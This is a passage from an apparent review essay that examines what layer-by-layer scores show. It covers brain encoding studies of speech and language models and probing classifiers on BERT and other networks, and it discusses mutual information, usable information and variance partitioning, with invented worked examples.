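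They also tested two other explanations. The areas around the primary cortex include some that respond mainly to speech or music, and the network had trained on speech and music, so its later layers might simply detect those categories. But the order remained when the researchers removed all speech and music, leaving 113 sounds. The order might also have come from the architecture, since later layers combine information over longer stretches of sound whatever their weights are. A copy of the network with random weights had an overall layer profile much like the trained network's (r = 0.88), so the architecture alone can produce much of the profile's shape. However, the best layers differed between regions only in the trained network.

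In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with 19 networks, of which nine were publicly available and ten were trained by the team. The networks' tasks ranged from recognising speakers to captioning sounds. The researchers used the recordings from the same eight people and another 20, all of whom had heard the same 165 sounds.

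Fifteen of the networks predicted the brain responses better than the acoustic model. In nearly all of these, the best-predicting layer for each of three non-primary areas was deeper than the one for the primary cortex. This difference was significant for all three areas in both groups of listeners (p < 0.005), and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer. They found the same order with RSA.

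This is good evidence that the order generalises across networks, but weaker evidence that it generalises across sounds, because both groups heard the same sounds and all 15 networks predicted the same recordings. The order also has only two steps, since the three non-primary areas did not differ reliably from one another. Kell and colleagues likewise found no compelling sign of the three-stage division that anatomists describe in other animals. A 2026 fMRI study in three languages found no progression across layers.

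The position of a region's best layer is much less certain than the order of the regions. Regression and RSA each gave nearly the same best layers in the two groups of listeners (R² = 0.87 and 0.94), but the best layers from one method explained only 21% of the variance in those from the other. Tuckute and colleagues' results therefore support the claim that one region comes later than another, but give little support to matching a region to a specific layer, such as layer 8.

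### From the auditory nerve to speech cortex

A longer sequence of stages would make a stronger test. In *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks*, Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues (2023) compared five speech networks with four stages of hearing, from the auditory nerve to the superior temporal gyrus, an area beyond the primary auditory cortex that responds strongly to speech. They recorded responses at the two cortical stages from nine people, using electrodes on the surface of the brain. They used biophysical simulations for the other two stages, with 50 neurons for the auditory nerve and 100 for the midbrain. All the responses were to English sentences.

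The researchers divided each network's score by that of a regression on hand-picked acoustic and phonetic features, so 1 means equally good. These are the results for HuBERT, whose 12 transformer layers follow a front end of convolutional layers that process short stretches of sound:

| Stage of hearing | Source of the responses | Best transformer layer | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory nerve | Simulation | 1 | 1.40 |
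| Midbrain | Simulation | 1 | 1.76 |
| Primary auditory cortex | Recording | 1, but all about equal | 1.03 |
| Superior temporal gyrus | Recording | 10 | 1.23 |

The peaks move in the expected direction, but half of the sequence is simulated. The simulations calculate responses directly from the sound, so their match with early layers mainly shows that early layers stay close to the sound. Among the recorded areas, the superior temporal gyrus was the only one where some layers predicted responses clearly better than others, and in the primary cortex no layer predicted better than the hand-picked features. The peak at layer 10 is also broad. For electrodes with sustained responses to speech, layers 6 to 12 did not differ significantly in accuracy. For electrodes that responded mostly to the beginnings of sentences, layer 5 was the most accurate but was significantly better only than layer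 1.

Li and colleagues give better evidence that depth matters when they test why late layers predict the superior temporal gyrus well. They measured how closely each layer's attention followed the boundaries of neighbouring speech sounds and syllables. Attention to earlier speech sounds and syllables generally increased with depth, though not in an untrained copy of HuBERT. The layers that followed these boundaries more closely also predicted the superior temporal gyrus better, but they did not predict the earlier stages better.

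The researchers then compared responses to English and Mandarin. An English-trained HuBERT predicted English speakers' responses to English better than their responses to Mandarin, and the gap in relative score grew from 0.16 after the convolutional front end to 0.31 at layer 10. A Mandarin-trained HuBERT showed the reverse with three Mandarin speakers, and the gap grew from 0.29 to 0.41 at layer 9. A model based only on the spectrogram had no significant gap in either group. The late layers therefore contain language-specific information that helps predict the responses. But these comparisons always paired a network with listeners who spoke its language. An English-trained network may simply extract better features from English, in which case it would show the same gap with listeners who don't know English.

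Matching layers to stages of processing also requires brain areas to be ordered by stage, and Li and colleagues themselves reject the traditional picture in which one area handles sounds, the next syllables and the next words. In *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches*, Gadonneix, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings from eight electrode arrays, each 3.2 millimetres wide, in two patients who were trying to speak. In each array they picked the ten electrodes that best tracked speech sounds, the ten best for syllables and the ten best for words. On average, about nine electrodes were in all three groups. The overlap may arise partly because electrodes with a clean signal track everything well, and producing speech differs from hearing it. But if listening areas are similarly mixed, the best layer for an area is an average over several kinds of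 response.

### An order in time

Another version of the argument matches layers to times in the brain's response instead of to brain regions. The response to a word develops over hundreds of milliseconds after the word begins, and early layers might match the early part of it. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) tested this with 22 language models and MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. They reversed the usual encoding model by predicting each layer's activations from the MEG signal at one moment at a time. For nine layers spread through each model, they found the period in which the prediction reached at least 95% of its maximum, and took the middle of that period as the layer's peak time.

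Deeper layers peaked later, with a correlation between depth and peak time of 0.99 averaged over nine language models, but untrained versions of the models did not show this order. The order held within each of the three listeners and also appeared in Mamba and RecurrentGemma, which aren't standard transformers. Raugel and colleagues conclude that the brain and language models have similar representations and also "a similar computational path".

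As with the rank correlations for Whisper, a correlation of 0.99 does not show how far apart the nine peak times are. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so the nine layers are not independent tests, and a gradual drift in peak time will often correlate strongly with depth. This dependence can't explain why the drift was in the same direction across models, so the order is probably real.

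The order is harder to interpret, because peak time depends on both when a match begins and how long it lasts. Suppose an early layer's score stays near its maximum from 300 to 400 milliseconds, and a late layer's from 300 to 600. Their peak times are 350 and 450 milliseconds, although both matches began at the same time. A layer that tracks slowly changing information could therefore seem to match a later step in processing.

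Another possible reason late layers best predict later MEG signals is that those signals include the response to the next word. A listener hears that word a few hundred milliseconds after the current one, and most of these models learn to predict it, so their last layers must contain information about it. This explanation is conjecture, but it fits the result for BERT and RoBERTa, which learn to fill in masked words and showed no significant order. Raugel and colleagues found the order both for the most expected words (r = 0.92) and for the most surprising (r = 0.83), but they sorted words by each word's own predictability, and this explanation depends on the predictability of the following word.

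Intracranial recordings locate responses more precisely than MEG does. In *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding*, Ciferri, Boccato and colleagues (2026) used recordings from 1,330 electrodes in nine people who listened to a 30-minute podcast. They predicted the activity around each word from Whisper's encoder, using a small recurrent network instead of ridge regression. Layer 4 of 6 predicted best overall. It was significantly better than every other layer except layer 5 in a test that treated each person as one data point. Early layers predicted best before and around the start of a word, and middle layers predicted best afterwards.

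Ciferri and colleagues treat the middle layers' strength as support for a hierarchical match, but a single peak is weaker evidence than an ordered match would be. The shift over time is the relevant evidence, and their significance test does not cover it because the test uses scores averaged over the whole period. The early part of the shift also depends on the preceding speech. When the researchers removed the 200 milliseconds of audio before each word, the peak before the word's onset vanished. They state that their analyses are correlational and don't establish causal mechanisms.

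The peak at layer 4 also conflicts with the EEG result for the same version of Whisper, whose last layer best predicted responses to attended speech. One reason may be that Ciferri and colleagues gave Whisper about two seconds of audio around each word, while Anderson and colleagues gave it up to 30 seconds of preceding speech. Late layers may predict better than earlier ones only when the model has long context.

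### The classical pipeline in BERT

Researchers made a similar claim about language models without using brain data. Older language software analysed a sentence in fixed steps. It labelled parts of speech, worked out the grammatical structure, found names, identified who did what to whom, and finally resolved coreference, which means linking expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Maria" and "she". Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained probes for these tasks on BERT, a language model that reads the words on both sides of each position. The tasks appeared across BERT's layers in the same order, from parts of speech to coreference.

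They did not simply look for the layer with the highest accuracy. Their first statistic comes from a probe that can use all the layers at once. The probe receives a weighted average of the layers' vectors,

s₀h(0) + s₁h(1) + … + s_L h(L)

where L is the number of layers and training sets the weights s, which are positive and add up to 1. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on layers 1, 2 and 3, it is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.1. A high weight on layer 7 shows that the probe drew on the vector there, but that vector includes whatever earlier layers added.

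The second statistic, the expected layer, deals with this problem. Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes, the first with access only to layer 0, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on. The gain at layer ℓ, written Δ(ℓ), is the improvement in score when the probe gets access to that layer. The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

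Here is the calculation for a network with four layers, with invented scores:

| Layers the probe can use | Part of speech (gain) | Coreference (gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 70% |
| 0 to 1 | 91% (6) | 71% (1) |
| 0 to 2 | 94% (3) | 73% (2) |
| 0 to 3 | 95% (1) | 77% (4) |
| 0 to 4 | 95% (0) | 80% (3) |
| Expected layer | 1.5 | 2.9 |

Once a probe can read a property from earlier layers, later layers that only carry it forward add no gain. The expected layer is therefore better evidence of where something changes than an ordinary layer profile is. But when a new layer does add a gain, it may have computed the property or only made existing information easier for the probe to read.

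Descriptions of the result have not always distinguished the computation a layer performs from the information it contains. An early abstract of *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* presented the probes as a way to explore the computation performed at each layer, while the later abstract refers to where the network captures linguistic information. Tenney and colleagues also traced single sentences through BERT and found that it often revised an early decision, such as a word's label, using information that became available in higher layers. The steps followed the classical order on average, but unlike the older software, BERT did not finish one step before starting the next.

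In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined these probes and a similar set from 2019, and concluded that the separation into stages "lacks conclusive empirical support". They built a probe called GridLoc that also accounts for a word's position, the round of training and the random seed, and used it to find stronger regularities than those across layers. They argue that BERT has linguistic structure, but that a layer's depth may not be the best way to explain it.

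*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) presents the pipeline as an established finding, while *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) describes this line of work as largely abandoned because its methods could not disentangle their results. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (2025) points out that most of the layer-by-layer evidence comes from older models, often BERT.

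In newer models, the boundaries between stages are hard to locate. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) used probes for seven properties, from parts of speech to a sentence's position in the text, to estimate two boundaries between groups of layers. For most of the models, the data fit almost any division into stages. In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, the 95% confidence interval ran from layer 3 to layer 62 for the first boundary and from layer 16 to layer 76 for the second. Qwen1.5-14B was an exception, with intervals no more than two layers wide.

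### Whether the order tracks context instead of content

Besides representing more abstract content, later layers usually draw on more of the surrounding speech or text, and their activations may change more slowly. Li and colleagues found a similar trend along the auditory pathway. They estimated that responses to a sound lasted up to about 100 milliseconds in the simulated nerve and midbrain, about 200 in the primary cortex, and 300 or more at some electrodes in the superior temporal gyrus. Late layers could therefore match late regions because both combine information over longer periods, even if they extract different things from it.

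The mix of short and long dependencies in a test set can also create an apparent pipeline in probes. Suppose a network resolves dependencies on a neighbouring word by layer 2 and on a distant word by layer 8, whatever the task. If 80% of the part-of-speech examples need only a neighbouring word, the average layer is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2. If only 30% of the coreference examples do, the average is 6.2. Part of speech then seems to come first, even though the network handles both tasks at the same layer when the distance is the same. A test set with mostly distant part-of-speech examples and mostly nearby coreference examples would reverse the order.

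Tests with random and shuffled weights partly address this objection for the fMRI studies. In a convolutional network like the one Kell and colleagues used, the architecture fixes how much of the sound each layer can cover, so randomising the weights removes what the network has learned but keeps that coverage. The order between regions disappeared when the weights were randomised, so coverage alone does not explain that order. Averaging activations over each two-second sound also removed most differences in how fast they change.

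The same control is weaker for transformers, because training also changes how much context they use. The untrained HuBERT did not attend increasingly to earlier speech sounds and syllables as the trained one did. It therefore lacks both the long context and the learned content, and a worse match could come from lacking either. Li and colleagues have some evidence that the amount of context alone does not explain the difference. When they gave the regression longer delays for the convolutional layers, those layers still predicted the superior temporal gyrus less well than the deeper transformer layers did. Slowly changing activations alone also do not explain why, in EEG, Whisper's scores rose with depth for attended speech but not for ignored speech.

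The order in time depends on context. Raugel and colleagues varied how much text one Llama model received before each word, while the brain recordings stayed the same. The correlation between layer depth and peak time was 0.19 and not significant without context, and 0.93 with 1,000 words of context. Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that later stages of processing combine a word with its context, but this makes the claim more modest. A late match would then show that a response depends on more context, but not whether the brain or the network is working out grammar, meaning or something else.

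### An ordered match without the expected invariance

A direct way to test the view is to choose a property that should change from stage to stage and check whether the network reproduces the change. Invariance is a good candidate. People recognise a word despite echoes, noise or whispering, so later stages of hearing should respond to the word in much the same way however it sounds. Liao, Boebinger and colleagues (2024), in *Deep neural networks, trained on invariant recognition tasks, struggle to predict hierarchical invariance*, recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 13 patients who listened to original and altered speech, including versions with filtering, echoes, background noise and a simulated whisper.

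For each electrode, they correlated the response to the original speech with the response to the altered speech, and corrected for recording noise. A high correlation means the alteration made little difference to the response. This invariance increased with distance from the primary auditory cortex, as expected if processing is hierarchical.

The researchers then fitted encoding models with HuBERT and two convolutional networks trained to recognise words, speakers and background sounds. All three networks predicted the responses better than an acoustic model, and all three showed the ordered match, with later layers better at predicting areas further from the primary cortex (p < 0.001). But the invariance of the predicted responses was about the same across the cortex, and the networks were no better than the acoustic model at predicting how invariance varies between areas.

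This result seriously weakens the inference from an ordered match to a shared sequence of processing, because growing invariance is one of the main things a hierarchy of hearing should produce, and the match appeared without it. The networks do have some invariance. In Kell and colleagues' network, probes came close to their best accuracy at recognising words in noise only in the later layers, so those layers contained information that survives noise. They may also contain details that change with noise, and the regression may have used those details to predict brain responses. If so, the fault lies in the regression, and the networks could still resemble the brain. But the same regressions produced the ordered match, so anyone who blames them for the missing invariance also needs a reason to trust the order they found.

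## The view that a layer's score shows only what can be read out there

A more cautious view is that a layer's score shows only how well one kind of regression or probe can extract a property from that layer's activations. A late layer could then score higher than an early one without containing any information that the early one lacked. The argument starts from the fact that a network calculates each layer's activations only from those of the previous layer.

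### Why later layers hold no extra information

Let Z₁ stand for the vectors at all positions after layer 1, Z₂ for those after layer 2, and Y for the target. The mutual information between Y and Z measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If Y is whether a subject is singular or plural, and both are equally common, then H(Y) is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit if the activations determine Y and 0 if they carry no information about it.

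The data processing inequality is a theorem about such chains of calculations:

I(Y; Z₂) ≤ I(Y; Z₁)

Anyone who has Z₁ can compute Z₂ by running layer 2, so Z₁ contains all the information about Y that Z₂ does. The same holds for every later layer, and the original input contains at least as much information about Y as any of them.

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) noted that probes can do better at later layers even though the pixels already contain all the information the network ever has about the picture. They trained linear probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier, to name the object in a picture. The probes were wrong 99% of the time on the raw pixels and 31% of the time at the last layer probed, with an almost steady improvement in between. Alain and Bengio compare the pixels to a photograph of a lion printed as a page of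 hexadecimal code. The page contains everything in the photograph, but a person on the savannah couldn't decode it in time to avoid the lion. Rising accuracy across layers therefore shows that the network has changed the format of its information without adding to it.

In language models, information about the prompt may not decline across layers. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a standard text-generating transformer almost surely gives different vectors to different prompts, both before and after training. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same vector. They also recovered exact prompts from the activations of a single layer. Their algorithm runs the model on candidates for the first token (a word or word-piece) and keeps the one that reproduces the recorded vector.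 It then does the same for each later token in turn.

If the text can be recovered from every layer, then every layer holds as much information about grammar as the text does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reached this conclusion for BERT in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, assuming that BERT never gives two words in context the same vector. They argue that a perfect probe would score the same at every layer, so researchers could use it to learn about language but not about the network.

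The inequality also applies to brain scores, because a speech model computes its activations from the audio. No layer can hold more information about a listener's EEG than the audio does. Even when Whisper's scores rise with depth, its complete later layers cannot contain any information about the EEG that the earlier ones lacked. But this applies only to complete activations. Anderson and colleagues kept ten principal components from each layer, and ten from a late layer can hold more information about the EEG than ten from an early one.

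### Why a single position can gain information

Most probes use the vector at one position. The data processing inequality does not apply to one position alone, because attention brings in information from other positions.

Suppose attention copies the plural marking from "letters" to "aunt" in "The letters from my aunt were late". The information at "aunt" about whether the subject is plural then rises from 0 bits to as much as 1. The information in the whole layer stays the same, because the vector for "letters" already held it. A rising profile at "aunt" may therefore show only that the network moved information, not that it worked out anything new about the subject.

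Even this rise may happen very early. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues concerns the vector at the last position, and the same reasoning should apply to a network cut off after its first layer. If so, the vector that layer 1 of a text-generating model produces for "aunt" would almost certainly differ between the singular and plural versions of the sentence. The difference may be far too small for a probe trained on a few thousand sentences to find. If a later layer enlarges the difference, the profile rises again, but only because the information has become easier to extract.

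Encoding models for speech fall between the two cases because they use the activations from a few hundred milliseconds of audio. HuBERT's attention can bring in speech from well outside that window, so a later layer may contain information that the regression could not get from the same window of an earlier layer.

### An example with two bits

A small invented network shows how a change of format raises a score. Suppose it processes sentences such as "The letters was late" and, after layer 1, stores two bits on separate axes of the vector at the verb. Bit a is 1 if the subject is plural, and bit b is 1 if the verb is plural. The sentence has an agreement error when exactly one of the bits is 1, which is the exclusive-or of a and b.

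A linear probe for errors calculates w₁a + w₂b + c and reports an error if the result is positive. To be right every time, it would have to meet four conditions:

- for a singular subject and verb, c < 0
- for a plural subject and singular verb, w₁ + c > 0
- for a singular subject and plural verb, w₂ + c > 0
- for a plural subject and verb, w₁ + w₂ + c < 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, while adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0. These can't both be true, so no linear probe can get all four combinations right. It can get at most three right, which is 75% accuracy if the combinations are equally common. But the two bits fully determine whether there is an error, and a probe with one hidden layer could reach 100%.

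Now suppose the MLP in layer 2 calculates

x = max(0, a + b) − 2 × max(0, a + b − 1)

and adds the result to a third, empty axis. If neither bit is 1, x is 0. If one is, x is 1. If both are, x is 2 − 2 = 0. The third axis now holds the exclusive-or, and a linear probe gets 100% by using that axis alone. The amount of information about agreement errors was 1 bit before layer 2 and is 1 bit after it.

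Layer 3 computes something unrelated to agreement and adds nothing to these three axes. The residual stream carries x forward unchanged, so the probe gets 100% at layer 3 too. With more such layers, the profile would be a long plateau, and small chance variations in the data would determine which layer scored highest.

A later layer can even score higher than the layer that computed the feature being predicted. Suppose layer 4 triples the value on the third axis, and a researcher uses ridge regression to predict x from 400 sentences, 100 for each combination. After the mean is subtracted, the squared values on that axis add up to 100 at layers 2 and 3. A penalty of λ = 100 then halves the fitted weight, and the regression explains 75% of the variance. At layer 4 the squared values add up to 900, so the same penalty reduces the weight by only a tenth, and the regression explains 99%.

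| After layer | Values on the three axes | What the layer did | Best linear classifier | Variance explained by ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, 0 | Stored the two bits | 75% | 0% |
| 2 | a, b, x | Calculated x | 100% | 75% |
| 3 | a, b, x | Nothing relevant | 100% | 75% |
| 4 | a, b, 3x | Tripled x | 100% | 99% |

With ridge regression, the score peaks at layer 4, which only multiplied an existing number. Cross-validation would give a much smaller λ for data this clean, but noisy recordings with thousands of features often need a large λ.

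The sharp rise at layer 2 is better evidence of where the computation happened than the peak is, but it can also mislead. Suppose layer 2 had added only max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 when subject and verb are both plural and 0 otherwise. A linear probe could still detect every error, because the exclusive-or equals a + b minus twice this number. The score would jump to 100% at layer 2, even though the layer had calculated only whether both were plural and the probe had calculated the exclusive-or.

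### Plateaus in real networks

Real profiles often have the shape we would expect if later layers mostly copied information from earlier ones. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports linear probes that estimated the complexity of a text from the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 26 layers. The correlation was 0.766 at layer 4, peaked at 0.814 at layer 22 and was 0.801 at layer 24. *AdaptiveK* concludes that deeper layers capture complexity progressively better, but most of what the probe could use was already present at layer 4, and the next 18 layers raised the correlation by less than 0.05. The profile does not show whether the upper layers refined the estimate slightly or carried it forward while other changes made it a little easier to extract.

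When accuracy reaches a ceiling, it shows even less about the layers that follow. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) points out that once a linear probe's accuracy levels off in a deep image classifier, all the later layers look identical by that measure, even where another method finds that the network is still dividing broad classes into finer ones.

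Researchers nevertheless use probe accuracy to locate computations within a network. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of how language models add numbers, treats it as an indicator of the critical layers where information such as a carried digit becomes salient, and uses the order in which different kinds of information become decodable to describe how processing develops. Using the first layer where the digit is decodable, like using the expected layer that Tenney and colleagues used for BERT, avoids attributing the computation to later layers that only copy the result. But an earlier layer may already have computed the digit in a format that a linear probe can't use.

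A different experimental design can attribute a result to one layer. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) trains a decoder to reconstruct a layer's input from its output. The decoder has to undo only that layer's operation, so its success reflects how much of the input that layer preserves. It does not measure what the layer computes about a property such as agreement.

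### Usable information

Mutual information assumes an ideal predictor that can exploit any pattern, however complicated. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace it with a quantity that depends on which predictors are allowed. Let V be the set of allowed predictors, for example all linear classifiers. The usable information that Z provides about Y is

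I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

where H_V(Y | Z) is the smallest average value of −log₂ f(Y | Z) that any predictor f in V can achieve. The term f(Y | Z) is the probability that f gives to the correct answer after receiving Z. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no activations. The difference is how much the activations help the best allowed predictor.

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information and can't increase from layer to layer, but it can increase if V is restricted. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out the plain text from the encrypted text, so both contain the same information. But decrypting the message makes its content usable to someone who can read only plain text.

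In the two-bit example, linear classifiers get 0 bits of usable information about errors at layer 1, because on average they can do no better than giving each answer a probability of one half. They get 1 bit at layer 2. If V also includes classifiers with a hidden layer, the usable information is 1 bit at both layers.

Brain scores fit the same definition. Xu and colleagues show that for linear regression with a fixed error variance, usable information is the share of variance explained, R², multiplied by the variance of the target. An encoding model's score therefore estimates how much information about the EEG a linear regression can use. The ridge penalty and the amount of training data limit this further.

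### How the choice of probe changes the profile

If a layer's score depends on which predictors are allowed, changing them can change which layer scores best. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, showed this with XLS-R, a speech model with 24 transformer layers trained on many languages. They used probes to identify which of 76 words a short clip contained. With a linear probe, the estimated information about words was highest in the middle layers. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units extracted more. The most powerful probe included all the XLS-R layers after the one being tested and trained them further on the task. It extracted the most information, including from early layers where the linear probe did poorly.

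Each method can only underestimate how much information a layer contains, so the highest estimate is the closest. The linear probe's peak in the middle layers therefore does not show that XLS-R had more information about words there. But the most powerful method makes the layers hard to compare, because its probe for layer 1 has 23 trainable transformer layers, while its probe for the last layer is only linear. That method's estimate fell steeply near the top of the network, which Choi and colleagues attribute to the shrinking probe.

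The peak also depended on the task. It did not appear when the researchers identified 99 speech sounds instead of words, and it shrank when they used only words with more examples. Because the peak weakened or disappeared when the task became easier, it is weak evidence of a stage of processing.

A stronger probe doesn't always move the peak. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of written reasoning in a 42-layer language model, compared linear probes with small neural networks on a three-category task. The neural networks were about 7 percentage points more accurate at every depth, which raised the whole curve without changing its shape much. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) defines a peak separately for each combination of model, dataset, task, probe and method of extracting the activations. This is sensible, since nobody can know beforehand whether a profile will keep its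 shape when one of these changes.

A layer's score also depends on where within the layer the researcher takes the activations. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compared several points inside each layer of vision and language models. Choosing both the layer and the point within it improved accuracy much more than choosing the best layer of the residual stream.

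Using the most powerful probe possible does not solve the problem, because a real probe has to learn from limited data. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 deep networks for each estimate and kept the best. They compared BERT's vectors with those of fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's vectors can't hold less information about parts of speech than fastText's, because they identify both the word and its context. Yet the estimate for BERT was slightly lower in six of 11 languages. In Turkish it was lower by 0.13 bits, about 4% of the total. The estimates still reflected how easily the probes could learn the task from each kind of vector, not how much information the vectors held.

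### What Belinkov concludes about probe scores

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a widely cited review, sets out what a probe's score leaves open:

- Whether the score is high. Besides a baseline, a reader needs an estimate of the best possible result, and probes often do well even on untrained networks.
- Whether the network or the probe deserves the credit. A probe can memorise labels for individual words, which is why researchers invented control tasks with random labels.
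- Whether the network uses the property. The network's own task plays no part in the score.
- Whether the result holds beyond the dataset. A set of labelled sentences is an imperfect stand-in for a task such as parsing, and results for one trained network may not hold for others with the same architecture.
- Whether some other property matters more. The choice of what to probe for often depends on which labelled data already exist.

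The third point is the strongest objection to claims about what a layer does. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers trained networks on data where a property never varied, so it could not help with the task, but probes could sometimes still decode it. In other experiments, removing an easily decodable property from the activations did not always reduce the network's performance much.

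Belinkov argues that probes with better controls and measures can still support relative claims about how extractable a property is, but that absolute claims about the quality of a representation remain difficult. Barez and colleagues take a similar position and add that a low score doesn't show that a property is absent, because a different probe might find it.

### Why linear probes may still be informative

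The best reply to this view is that the network's own components also take in information largely through linear maps. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by fixed matrices. An MLP begins the same way, and the final layer of a language model turns its vector into word scores with another matrix. If a linear probe can extract a property, these components could probably extract it too. The probe's success would then show what information the next step in the network could use, as well as what the researcher's tools can extract.

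Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, turned this into a rule that a probe should have exactly the same form as the component whose access to information is being measured. They built a probe in the form of an attention head and trained it to recover the grammatical structure of sentences. They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its structure on average. The probe extracted 28.0 of these bits from layer 7 of BERT, the best layer, and far fewer from an untrained network. A more restricted probe, similar to those in earlier studies, extracted only 23 bits.

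The difference between 23 and 28 bits shows that "linear" only roughly describes what components can do. An attention head compares two positions by multiplying numbers from one with numbers from the other. If each position stores a bit as +1 or −1, the product gives the exclusive-or of the two bits. An MLP can calculate an exclusive-or from two bits at the same position, as layer 2 did in the example. So the next component may be able to extract a property that a linear probe cannot.

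The reply is also weaker for brain scores, because no component of HuBERT has to predict EEG. A linear map still makes sense there because the signals that mix at an electrode add approximately linearly, but this doesn't show that a layer's activations correspond to those signals.

The reply matters most for one of the four claims about a layer, the claim that a property is easiest to read out there. It gives that claim some significance for the network itself, if the probe resembles the network's next component. It adds little to the claim that the property is available, because any successful probe with a suitable baseline already supports that claim.

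The reply gives only limited support to the claim that the layer computes the property. Even if a rise in the profile reflects only a change of format, that change can be the computation. In the example, layer 2 worked out whether there was an agreement error, even though it added no information. A clear rise from one layer to the next is therefore evidence that something relevant changed between them, but a high score without a rise is not. When there is a rise, the layer may have calculated the property, copied it from another position, calculated something related, or removed other content that hid it.

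The reply establishes only that the network could use the property. Pimentel and colleagues tested whether BERT does use it by replacing their trained probe with BERT's own attention heads. No single head produced a pattern that closely resembled the grammatical structure, although several heads might each use part of it. They leave open whether BERT uses the 28 bits at all. Settling that would require changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output.

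## The view that controls turn a score into limited evidence

A middle position holds that a layer's score supports a claim to the extent that researchers have ruled out specific rival explanations. For example, a score taken to show that layer 7 encodes part of speech may only show that the layer encodes which word is present, since most words have the same part of speech wherever they occur. With a control that measures how much word identity could contribute, researchers can make a narrower but better-supported claim that the layer encodes something about part of speech that can't be determined from the word alone.

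In *Probing artificial neural networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky applied this reasoning from neuroscience to the probing of artificial networks. Neuroscientists already used the name "decoding from the retina" for the mistake of concluding that the retina recognises objects because a powerful enough classifier could identify them from its activity. Ivanova and colleagues recommend settling the research goal first, then choosing a probe to suit it. A researcher can use the most powerful probe available to learn whether a network's activations reveal a property, but needs a probe that resembles a later layer to learn what that layer could use.

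They suggest comparing two descriptions of a layer by predicting its activations from each, but they warn that the larger description usually predicts them better. A list of every letter in every word would almost certainly predict a layer's activations better than grammatical labels, but it would reveal little about how the layer represents language.

### Splitting variance between two networks

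Variance partitioning tests whether one set of features predicts anything that a rival set does not. The researcher fits an encoding model with set A, another with set B, and a third with both. *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025), a study of speech models, gives the formulas:

unique to A = R²(A and B) − R²(B)

shared = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A and B)

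Anderson and colleagues applied this to the layers of Whisper and wav2vec2 that best predicted their 19 listeners' EEG. Whisper's layer 12 scored r = 0.057, wav2vec2's layer 7 scored 0.055, and a model combining both layers scored 0.060. Squared, these are 0.325%, 0.303% and 0.360% of the variance in the EEG. The shared part is therefore 0.325 + 0.303 − 0.360, or about 0.267% using the unrounded squares.

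| Part | Share of EEG variance | Share of what both networks predict together |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.267% | 74% |
| Whisper only | 0.058% | 16% |
| wav2vec2 only | 0.035% | 10% |

Anderson and colleagues give about 75%, 15% and 9%. The small discrepancies are within rounding error. The three correlations are published to only three decimal places, so the shared part could be anywhere between about 68% and 80%.

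The split shows that Whisper's training in turning speech into words isn't needed to explain most of its score of 0.057. Layer 7 of wav2vec2, which learned from sound alone, predicts about four fifths of the variance that Whisper's layer 12 predicts. Only the remaining fifth could reflect something specific to Whisper. The split doesn't show which properties of speech the two networks have in common.

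Small unique parts are also easy to overestimate, because researchers often report their square roots to put them on the same scale as a correlation. Whisper's unique part of 0.058% then becomes 0.024. That is two fifths of the combined score of 0.060, but the unique part is only 16% of the explained variance.

The word "shared" can mislead too, because the formula can give a negative result. Suppose A is the true signal plus noise of equal variance, and B is that noise alone. A explains half the variance in the signal and B explains none. A regression on both can subtract the noise and explain all of it. The part unique to B is then 100% − 50% = 50%, although B alone explains nothing, and the shared part is 50% + 0% − 100% = −50%. Statisticians call this suppression. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) warns that suppression probably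 inflated the unique contributions in its own analysis.

Noise can also produce negative parts, which Anderson and colleagues set to zero. This common practice adds a bias. If a feature set contributes nothing, its estimates should scatter around zero, so replacing the negative ones with zero makes the average positive.

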